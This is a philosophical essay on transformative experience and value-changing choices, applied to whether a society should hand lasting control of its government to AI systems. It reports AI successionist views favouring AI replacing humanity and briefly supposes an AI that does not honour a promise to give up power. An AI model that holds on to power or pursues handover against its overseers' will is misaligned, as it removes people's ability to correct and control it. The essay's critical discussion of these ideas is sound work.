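# Transformative experience and the choice of a future that changes our values

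## Choosing a future that changes what people value

Some decisions change people, including the values they will later use to judge the decision. Someone who has a child may come to care about things that did not matter to them before, and will look back on the choice with a parent's concerns. The Yale philosopher L.A. Paul calls such an experience transformative because it teaches people what they could not have known without it and changes the core preferences that shape their other aims. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who wrote about the same difficulty before Paul, called the most deliberate decisions of this kind "opting". Both argued that the usual theory of rational choice fails here, because it requires people to choose by their own values and these choices change those values.

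Paul and Ullmann-Margalit were writing about individual lives. A whole society can face the same kind of choice, and people who build AI now openly debate one such choice, whether humans should hand over control. A handover is a transfer of lasting control over a society's important decisions from humans to AI systems, either all at once or gradually. Predecessors are the people who live before the handover, and successors are those whose values form after it.

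Suppose a society is considering handing its government over to AI systems that work well and harm nobody. Most of its members reject the idea. Everyone knows that if the handover goes ahead, the members' grandchildren will grow up approving of it and will think it was reckless for humans ever to run a country. If it does not go ahead, the grandchildren will grow up governing themselves and be glad that nobody gave that up. Which values should the society use to decide?

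Even if the decision is the members' to make, as they might reply, their values may not be the right ones to settle it. In 1959, Swiss men voted by about two to one against letting women vote in national elections, and few of their grandchildren would agree with them. A general rule of deferring to the grandchildren is no better, because it would justify any regime that could teach children to love it.

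### What the standard calculation takes for granted

In decision theory, to prefer one thing to another is to want it more, all things considered. Theorists usually also require preferences to be transitive (whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C) and complete (for any two options, a person prefers one or is indifferent between them). If someone's preferences are orderly enough, a theorist can represent them with a utility function, which gives each option a number and gives higher numbers to the options the person prefers.

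When results are uncertain, the theory uses an option's expected utility, which is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. *Preference Change* (Strohmaier and Messerli, 2023), a short introduction to the subject, gives the example of someone deciding whether to apply to a university that has a 40 per cent chance of being disposed to accept them.

| | University would accept (40%) | University would refuse (60%) |
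|---|---|---|
| Apply | 20 | −10 |
| Do not apply | 0 | 0 |

Applying has an expected utility of 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × (−10) = 2. Not applying has an expected utility of 0, so the applicant should apply.

The 20 and the −10 reflect what the applicant wants on the day of the decision. Suppose that studying would make the applicant care much less about degrees, and value having made the effort and got in at only 5. The sum is then 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × (−10) = −4, so the applicant should stay at home. The odds and the facts about the university are the same in both sums. Only the valuation differs, and the calculation contains no rule for choosing between the applicant's 20 and the graduate's 5.

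The second sum also mixes two sets of values. An applicant whom the university rejects never becomes the graduate, so the −10 still reflects the old values while the 5 reflects the new ones. Adding them assumes a common scale for both sets, and the example doesn't provide one.

The assumptions of Leonard Savage's 1954 version of the theory exclude the problem. As Strohmaier and Messerli explain, Savage required the utility of a result to be independent of the action that produced it and the state of the world in which it occurred. New information can change the probabilities, and through them the choice, but not the values of the results. Richard Jeffrey's later version is more flexible because it lets people have preferences about any proposition, including propositions about their own actions. But its basic form still uses one measure of desirability at a time, so it doesn't settle whether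 a chooser should defer to a measure they do not yet have.

In the handover case, the difficulty arises even without uncertainty. The predecessors rank human control first and the successors rank AI control first, even if both groups agree on every forecast.

### Learning a fact and changing at the root

Not every change of mind raises this problem. Strohmaier and Messerli describe a person choosing between two lottery tickets, who has no reason to favour either until they learn that one has won, and then strongly prefers it. Before the draw, the person might give that ticket a 0.001 per cent chance of winning. When they learn the winning number, they raise this to something like 99.999 per cent, allowing for the possibility that they misread the ticket. They wanted a winning ticket all along, and only their information about which one it was has changed. Strohmaier and Messerli call this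 a derived preference change, and the standard theory handles it easily.

Strohmaier and Messerli contrast this with the case of an outgoing person who learns by letter that someone they loved has died, and who afterwards no longer cares for company. The letter also brings information, but it causes the change without giving a reason for it, because the person has no deeper preference in light of which the news makes parties a worse idea. Strohmaier and Messerli call a preference fundamental if no other preference, together with the person's beliefs, justifies or underlies it. A fundamental preference change, in their terms, happens when such a preference alters, appears or disappears.

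Much in the handover case depends on what kind of change separates the grandparents from the grandchildren. Strohmaier and Messerli mention a citizen who prefers democracy both for its own sake and because it seems better at fighting corruption. Evidence that AI systems govern more honestly than ministers would remove the second reason but not the first. So a member who opposes the handover only because they expect bad government could treat the grandchildren's contentment as good news, and might reasonably change their mind. But that contentment has no bearing on the objection of a member who wants humans in charge even if they govern somewhat less competently.

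George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that everyone has the same basic preferences throughout life, and that apparent changes in taste come from altered circumstances or information. On their account, heroin users want euphoria just as other people do, but past use makes it harder for them to produce. Followers of fashion, likewise, always wanted social distinction, and jackets with shoulder pads stopped providing it. Applied to the handover, this argument would make the disagreement between generations factual. Grandparents and grandchildren would want the same safety, comfort and standing, and the grandchildren would know more about how to get them.

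Strohmaier and Messerli grant that a clever modeller can usually find an explanation that keeps tastes fixed, but they doubt that it is usually the best one. If preferences are brain states, they argue, it would be odd for heroin, which acts on the brain, to leave all the basic ones unchanged. They expect growing up and pregnancy to change basic preferences too. They also cite the philosopher Richard Bradley, who points out that the hidden beliefs needed to keep tastes constant can be as ad hoc as the changes of taste they replace. Franz Dietrich and Christian List, whom they cite as well, object that the method attributes an implausible number of beliefs to people.

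This reply is strongest where there is a known physical route, as with heroin. An upbringing is harder to classify. Schools and customs both inform and shape children, so the grandchildren's approval would probably be part knowledge and part altered taste, in proportions that are hard to measure. Briefing the predecessors on everything the grandchildren know, to see whether they come to agree, would not settle the matter, because being told something can itself fundamentally change a person, as the letter in Strohmaier and Messerli's example shows. A predecessor who favoured the handover after the briefing might have learned better, or might just have become a different person.

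The puzzle also depends on what "approve" means. Economists have often treated preferences as shorthand for behaviour, so that preferring A means choosing it when B is also available. Successors who never tried to take control back would then count as preferring AI rule, even if they never had the option. Strohmaier and Messerli treat preferences as mental states that cause and explain choices. The puzzle needs something like their view, because grandchildren who had merely stopped protesting would not have a judgment that conflicts with their grandparents'.

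### Three things a handover might do

A handover could change the values of people who are already alive. A voter who dreads it at forty may, at sixty, be alarmed by the thought of a human finance minister. Paul's work describes this situation, in which one person holds different values at different times. Center for Humane Technology's *Do You Want To Become A Vampire?* (2021), a podcast interview with Paul, applies her best-known example to technology. Someone who could become a vampire, and would then be glad of it, has to decide whether to go by their present preferences or the vampire's. The interview compares this to social media, where people have to decide whether to go by what they want now or what they will want once they are users. It also raises a worry about consent, because a designer whose product alters people's preferences may leave them with little basis for deciding whether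 to use it.

A handover could also shape the values of people not yet born, without changing anyone's existing preferences. The grandchildren in the example never held their grandparents' views, so they have no earlier selves with grounds for complaint. Nor can the grandparents treat the grandchildren's future satisfaction as their own. A handover that took effect only after everyone now living had died would not change their values, but it would still determine what their descendants came to care about. Every generation shapes the next one's values to some extent, but a handover would also give AI systems lasting control over the conditions in which each later generation grows up.

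A handover could also end with humans gone and other minds in their place. Those minds could approve of their world only if they wanted something. If a machine praised its world without valuing anything, its praise would not be a judgment that the humans before it could weigh against their own.

Merging humans with machines is hard to classify as either changing people or replacing them. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, complains that talk of AI taking humanity's place hides the more common ambition in Silicon Valley of having posthumans supplant the human species, provided they are transformed versions of existing people. Those with this ambition hope to merge with machines or upload their minds to computers. People who agree on all the engineering may still disagree about whether a person survives uploading. Uploading is an extreme case of changing a living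 person's values if the person survives, but it is replacement if the person dies in the process, however much the upload remembers.

### The dispute over succession and handover

Some people want AI to replace humanity. The journalist Sigal Samuel calls their movement AI successionism in *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (Vox, 2026). Its adherents think AI systems could become humanity's moral superiors, so it would be wrong to hold them back or even to align them with human values. Samuel describes an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025 on building a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to take humanity's place. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. The organiser, Dan Faggella, compared humanity to a torch that carries the flame of consciousness and asked whether people should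 let AI carry it if AI could take it much further. A researcher from a large AI company told Samuel that human extinction would be acceptable because AI systems learned from human writing, and the human spirit would in that sense live on.

Samuel answers that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to themselves. Faggella's comparison requires a standard that belongs neither to present humans nor to their successors, and by which the successors' experiences count for more. If Samuel is right, no such standard exists, and a successor can be "worthy" only by someone's standard. Her argument does not by itself show that this must be the predecessors' standard.

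*The Memetics of AI Successionism* offers an explanation of why such ideas catch on among AI developers in particular. People who build a technology they think is dangerous feel a strain, which makes them more receptive to any outlook in which their work is heroic and the future is good. This explanation suggests that building AI may already be shaping the values by which some of its builders judge the result, though it cannot show that successionism is false.

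Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes handover in the narrower sense, where humanity survives and entrusts its direction to AI, and reports that many people in San Francisco's AI circles regard this as one of the better outcomes. Teslo quotes a version from the blogger Scott Alexander: if people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, they might as well tell it to "arrange the world as you see fit". In that scheme, the predecessors' last decision is whether the AI is fully aligned, and after that their values have no official role.

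*Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports a Blue Rose Research survey that asked slightly more than 2,000 American adults about the futures that AI companies present as success. Sixty-eight per cent wanted humans to make all major decisions, 67 per cent took a negative view of a future run by AI, and 59 per cent rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI. Teslo reads this as a rejection of AI "gone right". The figures are consistent with most people opposing a handover to AI, but they do not distinguish respondents who would refuse even a perfectly benevolent AI ruler from those who simply do not believe that the ruler would be benevolent.

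In late November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the charge that he or his company favours a handover to AI. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that the charge was a fair inference from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the denial consistent with Amodei's earlier public statements, but also thinks that the companies that disown a handover have no workable alternative except not building superintelligent AI. If Mowshowitz is right, a society could end up with a handover that its members reject and its leaders disclaim, without anyone having put the choice to them.

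## Paul's argument about transformative experience

In *Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of *Transformative Experience*, Paul (2014) asks the reader to imagine having a single chance to become a vampire. One painless bite would bring immortality, great strength and new senses. Vampires have to avoid sunlight and drink blood, though modern ones get it from cows and chickens. All the reader's friends, whose lives and opinions used to be much like the reader's, have already become vampires. They love it and would never go back, but they say they can't explain why to a mere human.

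Paul thinks deciding on the friends' word alone would be suspect, because they now have vampires' preferences. In *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, Paul (2019) also suspects that Dracula's bite may itself distort what people want.

Nobody has to make this choice, but Paul thinks that deciding whether to have a first child has the same structure. *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (Paul, 2015) describes a couple who have the health and money to have a child and are working out whether they want one. They imagine life with and without children and compare the two. Guides for prospective parents recommend this, and suggest questions such as whether a baby would make a happy life happier. Paul concludes that neither choice can be rational if it is made this way.

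Her reason comes from the philosophy of mind. Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room and has learned every scientific fact about colour there. When she leaves and sees something red, she learns what seeing red is like. David Lewis made the same point with Vegemite, the Australian spread, whose taste nobody can learn from a description. Paul calls such learning an epistemic transformation, because Mary could gain this knowledge only by having the experience. Before she sees red, she doesn't know whether it will delight or frighten her, or how strongly.

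Paul compares having a first child to Mary's first sight of red. A woman without children has never been through the pregnancy, the birth, the exhaustion and the attachment to her own newborn. Involved fathers go through something comparable, and many say they began to change when they first held the baby. Parenthood usually also brings a personal transformation, a change in core preferences. Paul asks whether parents will still love their cat as much. They may also come to care less about their careers, or more about their child's welfare than their own.

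### The four premises

The argument runs as follows:

1. A personal choice of this kind should rest on what each outcome would be like for the person choosing.
2. Nobody can know what a transformative outcome is like before living through it.
3. Someone who doesn't know what an outcome is like has no value to enter for it in the calculation of expected utility.
4. The outcome also changes the preferences that would supply the value.

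If all four premises hold, the standard calculation can't justify either having the child or staying childless, so people who are sure they would hate parenthood are no better placed than people who long for it. Paul (2015) makes explicit in *Transformative Choice* that this conclusion applies only to people who decide on the basis of what they think being a parent would be like. The article on parenthood, online by 2013, relies mainly on the first three premises and leaves most of the puzzle about changed preferences to a footnote.

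Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the couple value life without children at 10. They value the foreseeable effects of having a child, such as the expense and having someone to inherit the farm, at −5 altogether. Let *x* be the value of what it is like to be a parent. Having the child is then worth *x* − 5, so they should do it if *x* is more than 15. Paul claims that the calculation fails here because they have no rational grounds for giving *x* even a rough value, and could guess it correctly only by luck.

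Decision theorists have rules for people who can't assign probabilities. Under maximin, they choose the option whose worst result is least bad, and under maximax, the option whose best result is best. Paul replies that people still have to assign values to the outcomes to use these rules. A diner in the American Midwest can play safe by ordering steak over an odd seafood dish, because they have eaten good steak and bad seafood before. Someone who has never tasted anything like Vegemite can't rank its best and worst cases against those of marmalade. She argues that labelling the outcomes "Vegemite tastes delicious" and "Vegemite tastes disgusting" doesn't help, because the labels leave out how intense the delight or disgust would be.

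### Whether the choice should rest on what it is like

People used to have children because they needed an heir or more workers on the farm, and Paul accepts that someone with such a reason can choose rationally. Similarly, if Australia paid foreigners a large sum to try Vegemite, they could sensibly eat it for the money without knowing how it tastes. But Paul thinks that in a choice as large as parenthood, the value of what the experience is like, *x*, could be high or low enough to outweigh everything else. She adds that choosing without regard to one's own future experience would mean giving up the way people now think about having children.

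Paul's critics deny that experience has to dominate the choice. In *Transformative Experience*, a survey of the debate, Villiger (2024) reports Antti Kauppinen's view that big life choices should be based on something objectively valuable that builds on a person's past efforts and fits their commitments. Krister Bykvist and Orri Stefánsson argue that Paul's problem affects only "texture fetishists", for whom an outcome's value depends very largely on how it feels to live through it. Villiger sides with Paul and holds that the unknown part of an outcome's value can always outweigh the known part.

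Sometimes people can choose rationally using only what they already know about their options. Chan (2023), in the Stanford Encyclopedia entry *Transformative Experience*, describes Rachel McKinnon's example of a trans person for whom not transitioning means severe depression and a risk of suicide. Those prospects are bad enough that the person can rationally transition without knowing exactly what life afterwards will be like. So the first premise describes one common way of choosing, and the argument doesn't apply to people who choose on other grounds.

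### How much people can know beforehand

Many philosophers think people know more about parenthood in advance than Paul allows. Elizabeth Harman, as Chan reports, points to people who have partly raised a much younger sibling or watched a close friend become a parent. Meena Krishnamurthy thinks that babysitting, or even raising a cat, is enough like parenthood to teach people something about it. Sharadin (2015) argues that reasonable expectations are enough for a rational decision. Some of these can be based on parts of parenthood other than feelings, such as losing sleep and running short of money, which many childless people already know about.

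Paul answers that other people's children are too different from one's own. Looking after a nephew teaches someone how to hold a bottle and change a nappy, but it doesn't bring the biological changes or the bond that come with having their own child. In Chan's account, she replies to Harman that someone with close enough experience might know what parenthood is like, in which case having a child would not be transformative for that person.

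This reply defends the second premise by narrowing it. Whether parenthood is transformative now depends on each person's history, and the argument may not apply to the eldest of six children. Paul needs a further reason to think that it applies to most first-time parents.

Amy Kind objects that imagining a transformative experience is harder than imagining an ordinary one but not different in kind. Someone who can imagine babysitting for the first time can build on that to imagine parenthood, and people with better imaginations get further. Nomy Arpaly thinks that people are mostly just bad at imagining, because the relevant details never occur to them. For example, few people have considered that if a giraffe drank coffee, the coffee would be cold by the time it reached the stomach. Both accounts attribute the ignorance to limits of skill and attention, which someone could in principle overcome.

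Ismael (2019), in *Experience, Transformation, and Imagination*, objects that Mary's room is the wrong model for most large decisions. Someone choosing between living in Tucson and New York has to imagine a different life from the inside. This is difficult but possible, and they can do it better or worse.

Paul (2019), in *Reply to Symposiasts*, agrees that people can train their imaginations and should try harder, but argues that they can't get over an "epistemic wall". She gives the example of telling a Vietnam veteran that you know what the fighting was like because you have seen a graphic film. The veteran would be right to object. But someone deciding whether to enlist may not need to know everything the veteran knows, and might learn enough from films and letters to decide against it.

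Cath makes this point more precisely in *Transformative Experiences and the Equivocation Objection*. Knowledge of what something is like comes in degrees, so "knowing what it's like" may mean different things in two premises. Childless people don't *fully* know what parenthood is like, but it is much less obvious that they need to know it fully before they can put any value on it. If the second premise is about full knowledge and the third is true only of some lesser knowledge, the conclusion doesn't follow. Cath thinks the replies open to Paul rescue at best some instances of the argument.

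Villiger also describes a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli, which found that people forecast their feelings about transformative outcomes no less accurately than their feelings about familiar ones. The forecasts may have been poor in both cases, but the result makes it odd to rule out imagination for parenthood while relying on it for everyday choices.

Paul's premise is strongest when someone gains or loses a whole sense. A person born deaf who is considering a cochlear implant has no lesser experience of hearing to build on. Chan finds that the arguments from similar experience and from imagination are weakest in such cases.

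### Using other people's reports

People may have a good idea of how much they would value an experience even if they have no idea what it is like. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, point out that few people know what a year of solitary confinement is like, but hardly anyone is unsure whether they would want it. Two people can also value the same sensation differently, as when a prisoner prefers sugar and her guard prefers salt. Information about what an experience is like is therefore distinct from information about its value.

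Their main example is the Mystery Closet, a funfair attraction that gives customers an experience almost none of them has had before. Thousands have gone in, all of them greatly valued it, and entry is free. Mary has no idea what she will find inside, but she should obviously go in because she has excellent evidence that she will be glad she did. In Chan's version, the closet is a box, and the people who look inside can't describe what it was like.

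Behavior can also provide such evidence. Dougherty and colleagues describe a dog racing along a beach with its tail wagging. Anyone watching can tell that the dog is having a good time, even though nobody knows what it is like to be a dog. Partial resemblance to a familiar experience helps too. People who can't stand anchovies have a reason to avoid Vegemite once they learn that it is also intensely salty.

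They also argue that Paul's original argument applies to too many decisions, since almost any decision might lead to some new experience. If Mary leaves her room and someone asks her on a date, accepting might one day lead to parenthood. By that argument, she would need to assign a value to parenthood before she could accept. Paul has since limited the argument to high-stakes cases.

In correspondence, Paul accepted that Mary could rationally rely on the reports about the closet, but replied that people disagree widely about how good many transformative experiences were. The research on parents that Paul reviews is mixed. On many measures, parents with children at home are less satisfied with life than other adults, while people who never had children report about the same satisfaction as parents whose children have grown up and left. One study found that fathers were more satisfied with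 life but mothers were not.

Dougherty and colleagues agree that such evidence is hard to use but deny that the novelty of the experience is the reason. They borrow an example from Adam Elga, in which a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Nobody can say how likely the next object is to be toothpaste, even though everyone knows what toothpaste is like.

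Pettigrew, in *Transformative experience and decision theory*, shows how to include such evidence in the calculation. The uncertain states of the world are ordinarily facts such as whether a coin lands heads. Pettigrew also includes facts about the chooser's own utilities. The couple don't know what *x* is, but they can list its possible values, since these are only numbers, give each a probability, and calculate as usual.

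In Pettigrew's example, a large survey of people from the couple's own population finds that 70 per cent put a high value on being a parent and 30 per cent a low one. If the high value is 40 and the low one is −20, the couple's expected *x* is 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × (−20) = 22. Subtracting 5 for the foreseeable effects gives 17, which is more than the 10 for staying childless. The couple have estimated *x* without learning what parenthood feels like. The method also answers Paul's complaint about the word "delicious", because the couple enter strengths of preference directly instead of working them out from a description.

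Sarah Moss's work on reference classes gives Paul some support. Chan's account of it uses the example of childbirth. Suppose half of all people who go through childbirth call it miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who may decline one doesn't know that her chance is 50 per cent, because she can't rule out belonging to the group with the lower rate. Parents may differ in ways that matter as much and are harder to spot, so a couple may not know their own chances even with ample survey data.

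The effect on the calculation can be large. Suppose the couple can't tell whether they belong to a group in which 70 per cent are glad to be parents or one in which 30 per cent are, and think each equally likely. Their overall chance falls to 50 per cent, the expected *x* falls to 10, and having a child is now worth 5, so they should stay childless. Pettigrew's method still gives an answer, because it needs only degrees of belief and Moss's argument concerns knowledge. But the couple can do this calculation only because the example specifies the groups. If nobody has identified the trait that separates contented parents from miserable ones, the 70 per cent figure is an unreliable basis for their decision.

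By 2019 Paul had given up the strict form of the third premise. She writes that "expert advice solves the value gap problem" in one sense, because it supplies values that people can't find for themselves. She still objects that it doesn't supply understanding. Someone can tell a blind man that green will be his favourite colour if he gains his sight, but he still won't know what he would be giving up his present skills and habits for.

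### Authenticity

Paul also objects to choosing on the basis of other people's reports, even accurate ones. She imagines Sally, who has always thought a child would make her happy but decides against having one because childless people do better, according to the statistics. She also imagines Anne, who has always expected to be miserable as a parent but has a child because the statistics favour it in her case. Paul finds both decisions bizarre, since the women's own feelings about having children seem to play no part in them.

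In her 2014 book, Paul says that a choice that relies on statistics lacks authenticity. In the passage Pettigrew quotes, we choose authentically when we decide "after assessing our preferences from our first-personal point of view". She compares relying on statistics to obeying a moral code we have never made our own, or following a group whose values we don't share.

Pettigrew thinks the comparison fails. He imagines a woman who relies on the survey and then learns that the respondents' tastes were drastically unlike hers in every other part of life. She would drop the survey, because she was using it to find out about herself. If she were simply deferring to the majority, she would keep relying on it. Dougherty and colleagues trace the worry to two senses of "first-personal". Deliberation can be first-personal because the chooser imagines the outcome from the inside, or because it aims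 at satisfying the chooser's own desires. They see a plausible link between authenticity and the second sense, and a choice based on reports can be first-personal in that sense too. On their reading, Anne has simply learned that she was wrong about what would satisfy her.

Villiger reports that Paul allows exceptions through "reflective replacement", where science predicts the value of an outcome so accurately that people can authentically rely on the prediction. Someone may refuse heroin on these grounds without imagining what it is like. If that refusal can be authentic, authenticity doesn't always require imagining the outcome, and the heroin case differs from Sally's in the quality of the evidence.

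Some evidence suggests that people share Paul's instinct. Oktar and Lombrozo, whose experiment Chan describes, asked people to choose between a partner who was the better match on paper and one with whom they felt more at ease. Most leaned towards the second, and people relied more on intuition when they thought authenticity was at stake. These results show what people want from such decisions, but they don't show that a choice based on evidence isn't the person's own.

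Ismael disputes the ideal itself. She argues that for Sartre and de Beauvoir, authenticity meant owning one's actions and never required a plan in which present values settle everything that follows. On her view, someone who marries in good faith expects the marriage to change them in ways they can't foresee. Paul agrees about welcoming uncertainty, but her concern is that people understand they are choosing what kind of person to become. She thinks they can do this by choosing either to discover a new self or to keep the one they have.

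So the general claim that reports make a choice inauthentic is weak. But Paul's lobotomy example is better than her example of Sally. Suppose everyone who has had a frontal lobotomy seems content afterwards, and experts predict that the next patient will be too. Nobody would take this as a good reason to have one, even if the prediction is accurate, because the operation produces the contentment.

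### When the outcome changes the preferences

Unlike lobotomy patients, the Mystery Closet's customers presumably come out with much the same tastes they took in, and they report that the closet satisfied those tastes. Suppose instead that the closet altered people so that they loved having been inside. The reports would be just as unanimous and the forecast just as reliable, but Mary could no longer use either to judge whether the closet suits her as she is.

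In a passage that Dougherty and colleagues quote from the 2014 book, Paul describes a vegetarian neighbour who practised Buddhism and yoga until a vampire bit her against her will. She now loves being a vampire. Her report is good evidence about how vampires feel, and she may well be right that others would feel the same. But it doesn't show whether her former self would have had any reason to want this.

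Pettigrew removes the ignorance by imagining that he must decide whether to adopt a child and knows exactly how each choice will turn out. At present he values time with friends above time with family, and adopting would mean more time with family and less with friends. If he adopts, his values will reverse and he will be pleased that he did, but if he doesn't, his values will stay the same and he will be pleased with that too. Even with all this information, he is still stuck between his present values and his future ones, like the university applicant.

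Some theorists think standard decision theory already solves the problem. Villiger cites Yoaav Isaacs, who holds that the theory works with current preferences and therefore always has an answer. That is true, but it gets the answer by giving future preferences no weight of their own. Under this rule, a person who knows they would be a devoted parent should count that devotion only as far as they already care about it. The mathematics of expected utility doesn't establish this rule, though someone may want to defend it on other grounds.

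Dougherty and colleagues reject the rest of Paul's argument but accept that shifting preferences are a real difficulty for decision theory. They add that the difficulty is old and has nothing to do with whether the experience is new. Overviews still tend to combine it with the problem of not knowing what the experience will be like. Crockett (2026), in *Transformative Experience*, presents the two as a single argument and describes the debate as still open. The preference problem has held up better. Not knowing what an outcome is like makes a decision harder, sometimes much harder, but people can often estimate its value in other ways. Changed preferences remain a problem even when every estimate is correct.

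The surviving argument is therefore narrower than the one Paul published on parenthood. If an option will change the preferences people use to judge its results, a correct forecast of how satisfied they will be does not by itself give them a reason to choose it. They must first decide how much those later preferences should count. Once they have decided this, they can calculate as usual, so the surviving argument doesn't show that transformative choices are irrational.

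### A handover, premise by premise

Paul's first premise does not fit a vote on handing government over to AI well. She was writing about personal choices and deliberately set moral and social considerations aside. Voters may care what their daily lives would be like under AI government, but they may care more about who is in charge, and some will die before the handover makes much difference.

It is hard to know in advance what living under such a government would be like. No society has gone through a handover, so there is nobody to ask who has experienced one. The nearest experiences, such as following a navigation app or living under a distant colonial power, resemble it only in part. Somebody who wants to know whether life would feel secure or humiliating is in something like Mary's position.

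Many of the things people would vote on aren't like this, because they concern laws, machines and institutions. People can ask who would command the army, whether an elected body could overrule the AI, who could switch it off, and whether any procedure existed for taking control back. The answers may be uncertain, since an AI might not honour a promise to give up power, but probabilities can handle this ordinary kind of uncertainty. Sharadin's argument that reasonable expectations are enough is therefore stronger here than it is for parenthood. A citizen who objects to any government that nobody can remove can assign a low value to an AI government of that kind without imagining life under it. People could also assign a value to a plan that was likely to kill them without imagining its result.

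Where feelings do matter, Pettigrew's method has little evidence to use. There is no survey of people who have lived through a handover, and Moss's problem is extreme here because the relevant group has no members yet. Forecasters might be able to say only that the chance of people finding the new life good is between 10 and 80 per cent. On the invented scale used for the couple, the expected value of what the new life is like would then be anywhere from −14 to 28, which would often be too wide a range to settle the decision.

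Better forecasting would narrow the range but wouldn't remove the difficulty about changed preferences. Suppose one town tries AI government for thirty years while the rest of the country watches. Its residents could report what life there is like, how often the system made mistakes and whether they ever managed to overrule it. People elsewhere should listen to them, but if the residents said they would never go back, people elsewhere would have to ask whether AI government had satisfied the residents' original values or given them new ones.

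## Ullmann-Margalit's big decisions: opting, converting and drifting

A town could come to live under AI government in several ways. Its residents might vote for the change, knowing it would be permanent and alter what they cared about. They might go along with it because they thought nothing could stop it. Or the council might give AI systems one task after another, without anyone deciding to change the form of government. Ullmann-Margalit's work helps separate these cases because she sorted people's biggest decisions by what they believed when they made them.

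In *Opting* (1984/85), Ullmann-Margalit compares decision theory to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not at very small or very large scales. Most decisions are middle-sized, and decision theory handles them well. For her, a decision is small if the person has no reason to prefer any of the options, as when someone offered a bowl of identical sweets just picks one. Big decisions transform the person who makes them. She considers only personal decisions of this sort, not official ones such as a statesman's decision to go to war.

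### The four marks of opting

First, opting changes the core of the person, by which Ullmann-Margalit means that it significantly affects both what they believe and what they want. Every choice changes a person a little, and those changes add up with age, but opting makes a sharp break. The break also has to come from the person's own decision. Someone who is drafted into the army or loses a close relative may change just as much without having opted.

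Opting is also irrevocable. People can undo most decisions well enough by apologising, paying compensation or going back to how things were. After opting, going back is either impossible or would take far too great a sacrifice. Ullmann-Margalit adds that the idea of going back may not even make sense. For example, returning home doesn't turn an emigrant into someone who never left.

The third mark is awareness. The person believes that they have a genuine choice between at least two viable options, that the choice will change their core, and that they can't take it back.

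Finally, the rejected option keeps what Ullmann-Margalit calls a "shadow presence" in the person's life. One of her examples is Edward VIII, who gave up the British throne for the woman he loved. An account of his later life would make little sense without mentioning the throne, whereas a biography can leave out the rejected options in small choices, such as which breakfast cereal to buy. People who have opted may go on judging how well their life has gone by comparing it with the one they turned down. She suspects that this mark may follow from the other three.

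Some people who opt choose between two new lives, like a gifted student who could become a concert pianist or a physicist. Others choose between a new life and the one they already have. A handover is the second kind of choice. Even a society that declined it might not carry on quite as before, because its members would know what they had turned down.

### The rationality base

The usual theory assesses a choice by the person's own beliefs and desires, which Ullmann-Margalit calls their "rationality base". Opting replaces one base with another, so the person who looks back on the decision assesses it by different beliefs and desires from the person who made it.

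A base can change at three levels. The top level consists of general principles of rationality, such as maximising expected utility. The bottom level consists of the particular probabilities and values that go into the calculation. The middle level is the way a person arrives at those figures, including what they notice, what they count as evidence and how they come to value things. Ullmann-Margalit thinks opting changes the middle level and can leave the top one unchanged.

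Changes at the bottom level are often easy to calculate. Suppose an academic is considering a job abroad. She thinks she has an 80 per cent chance of being happy there if the department is friendly and a 30 per cent chance if it isn't. At first she considers both equally likely, so her overall chance of being happy is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55. Then she visits, and becomes 90 per cent sure that the department is friendly. Her chance of being happy rises to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75. Richard Jeffrey developed this way of revising beliefs. It works here because the visit changed her belief about the department without changing the connections between her beliefs, which are the 80 and 30 per cent chances.

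Now suppose living abroad changes what she regards as friendly, and makes her care less about being happy than about doing work that matters. The 80 and the 30 no longer apply, and she can't work out new numbers from her old beliefs and values, because the connections themselves have changed. Ullmann-Margalit compares this to a gestalt switch, in which someone looking at an ambiguous drawing stops seeing a vase and sees two faces.

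Ullmann-Margalit concludes that a person about to opt can't know what their new base will be, but her argument doesn't support a claim that strong. The academic can't deduce her future outlook from her present one, but earlier emigrants' reports could help her predict it, just as parents' reports can help a childless couple.

Ullmann-Margalit's later paper, *Big Decisions* (2006), describes a man who correctly predicts how having a child will change him. He hesitates because all his friends became boring when they had children. Eventually he has a child, becomes as boring as he had feared, and is happy. Ullmann-Margalit calls him Old Person before the change and New Person after it, and asks who is entitled to say whether he opted rightly. As in Pettigrew's adoption example, the question is hard even though the forecast was accurate.

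The story of the boring father appears only in a note, and the later paper still mainly emphasizes ignorance. *Changing one's mind* (Ben-Menahem, 2020) quotes Ullmann-Margalit as calling opting "a gamble on one's future self". But the boring father is the better model for a handover in which the predecessors already know that their grandchildren will approve.

### Rational, reasonable and not mad

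Ullmann-Margalit concludes that the usual notion of rational choice doesn't cover opting. Calling someone's choice "rational" can mean that they chose the best option, that they chose reasonably, or just that they weren't mad. Her argument concerns only the first sense. Calling an option best requires a base from which to assess it, and a person who opts has one base before the decision and another after it.

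She doesn't think this makes people who opt mad or irrational. To be irrational, a person has to depart from a rational way of doing something, and there may be no rational way to opt. She leaves open whether people can opt reasonably, although she describes one strategy that she considers reasonable.

In *Transformative Choices*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2015) doubts that such cases threaten rational choice. She has in mind a much broader range of theories than expected utility, including any that base the rationality of a choice on the value of the options or the reasons for and against them. If being a parent is worthwhile whatever a person's tastes, then the boring father's question has the same answer for Old Person and New Person. This is a good reply for anyone who believes in values that don't depend on what people want, but it doesn't help the theory that Ullmann-Margalit was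 criticising, which takes people's desires as given.

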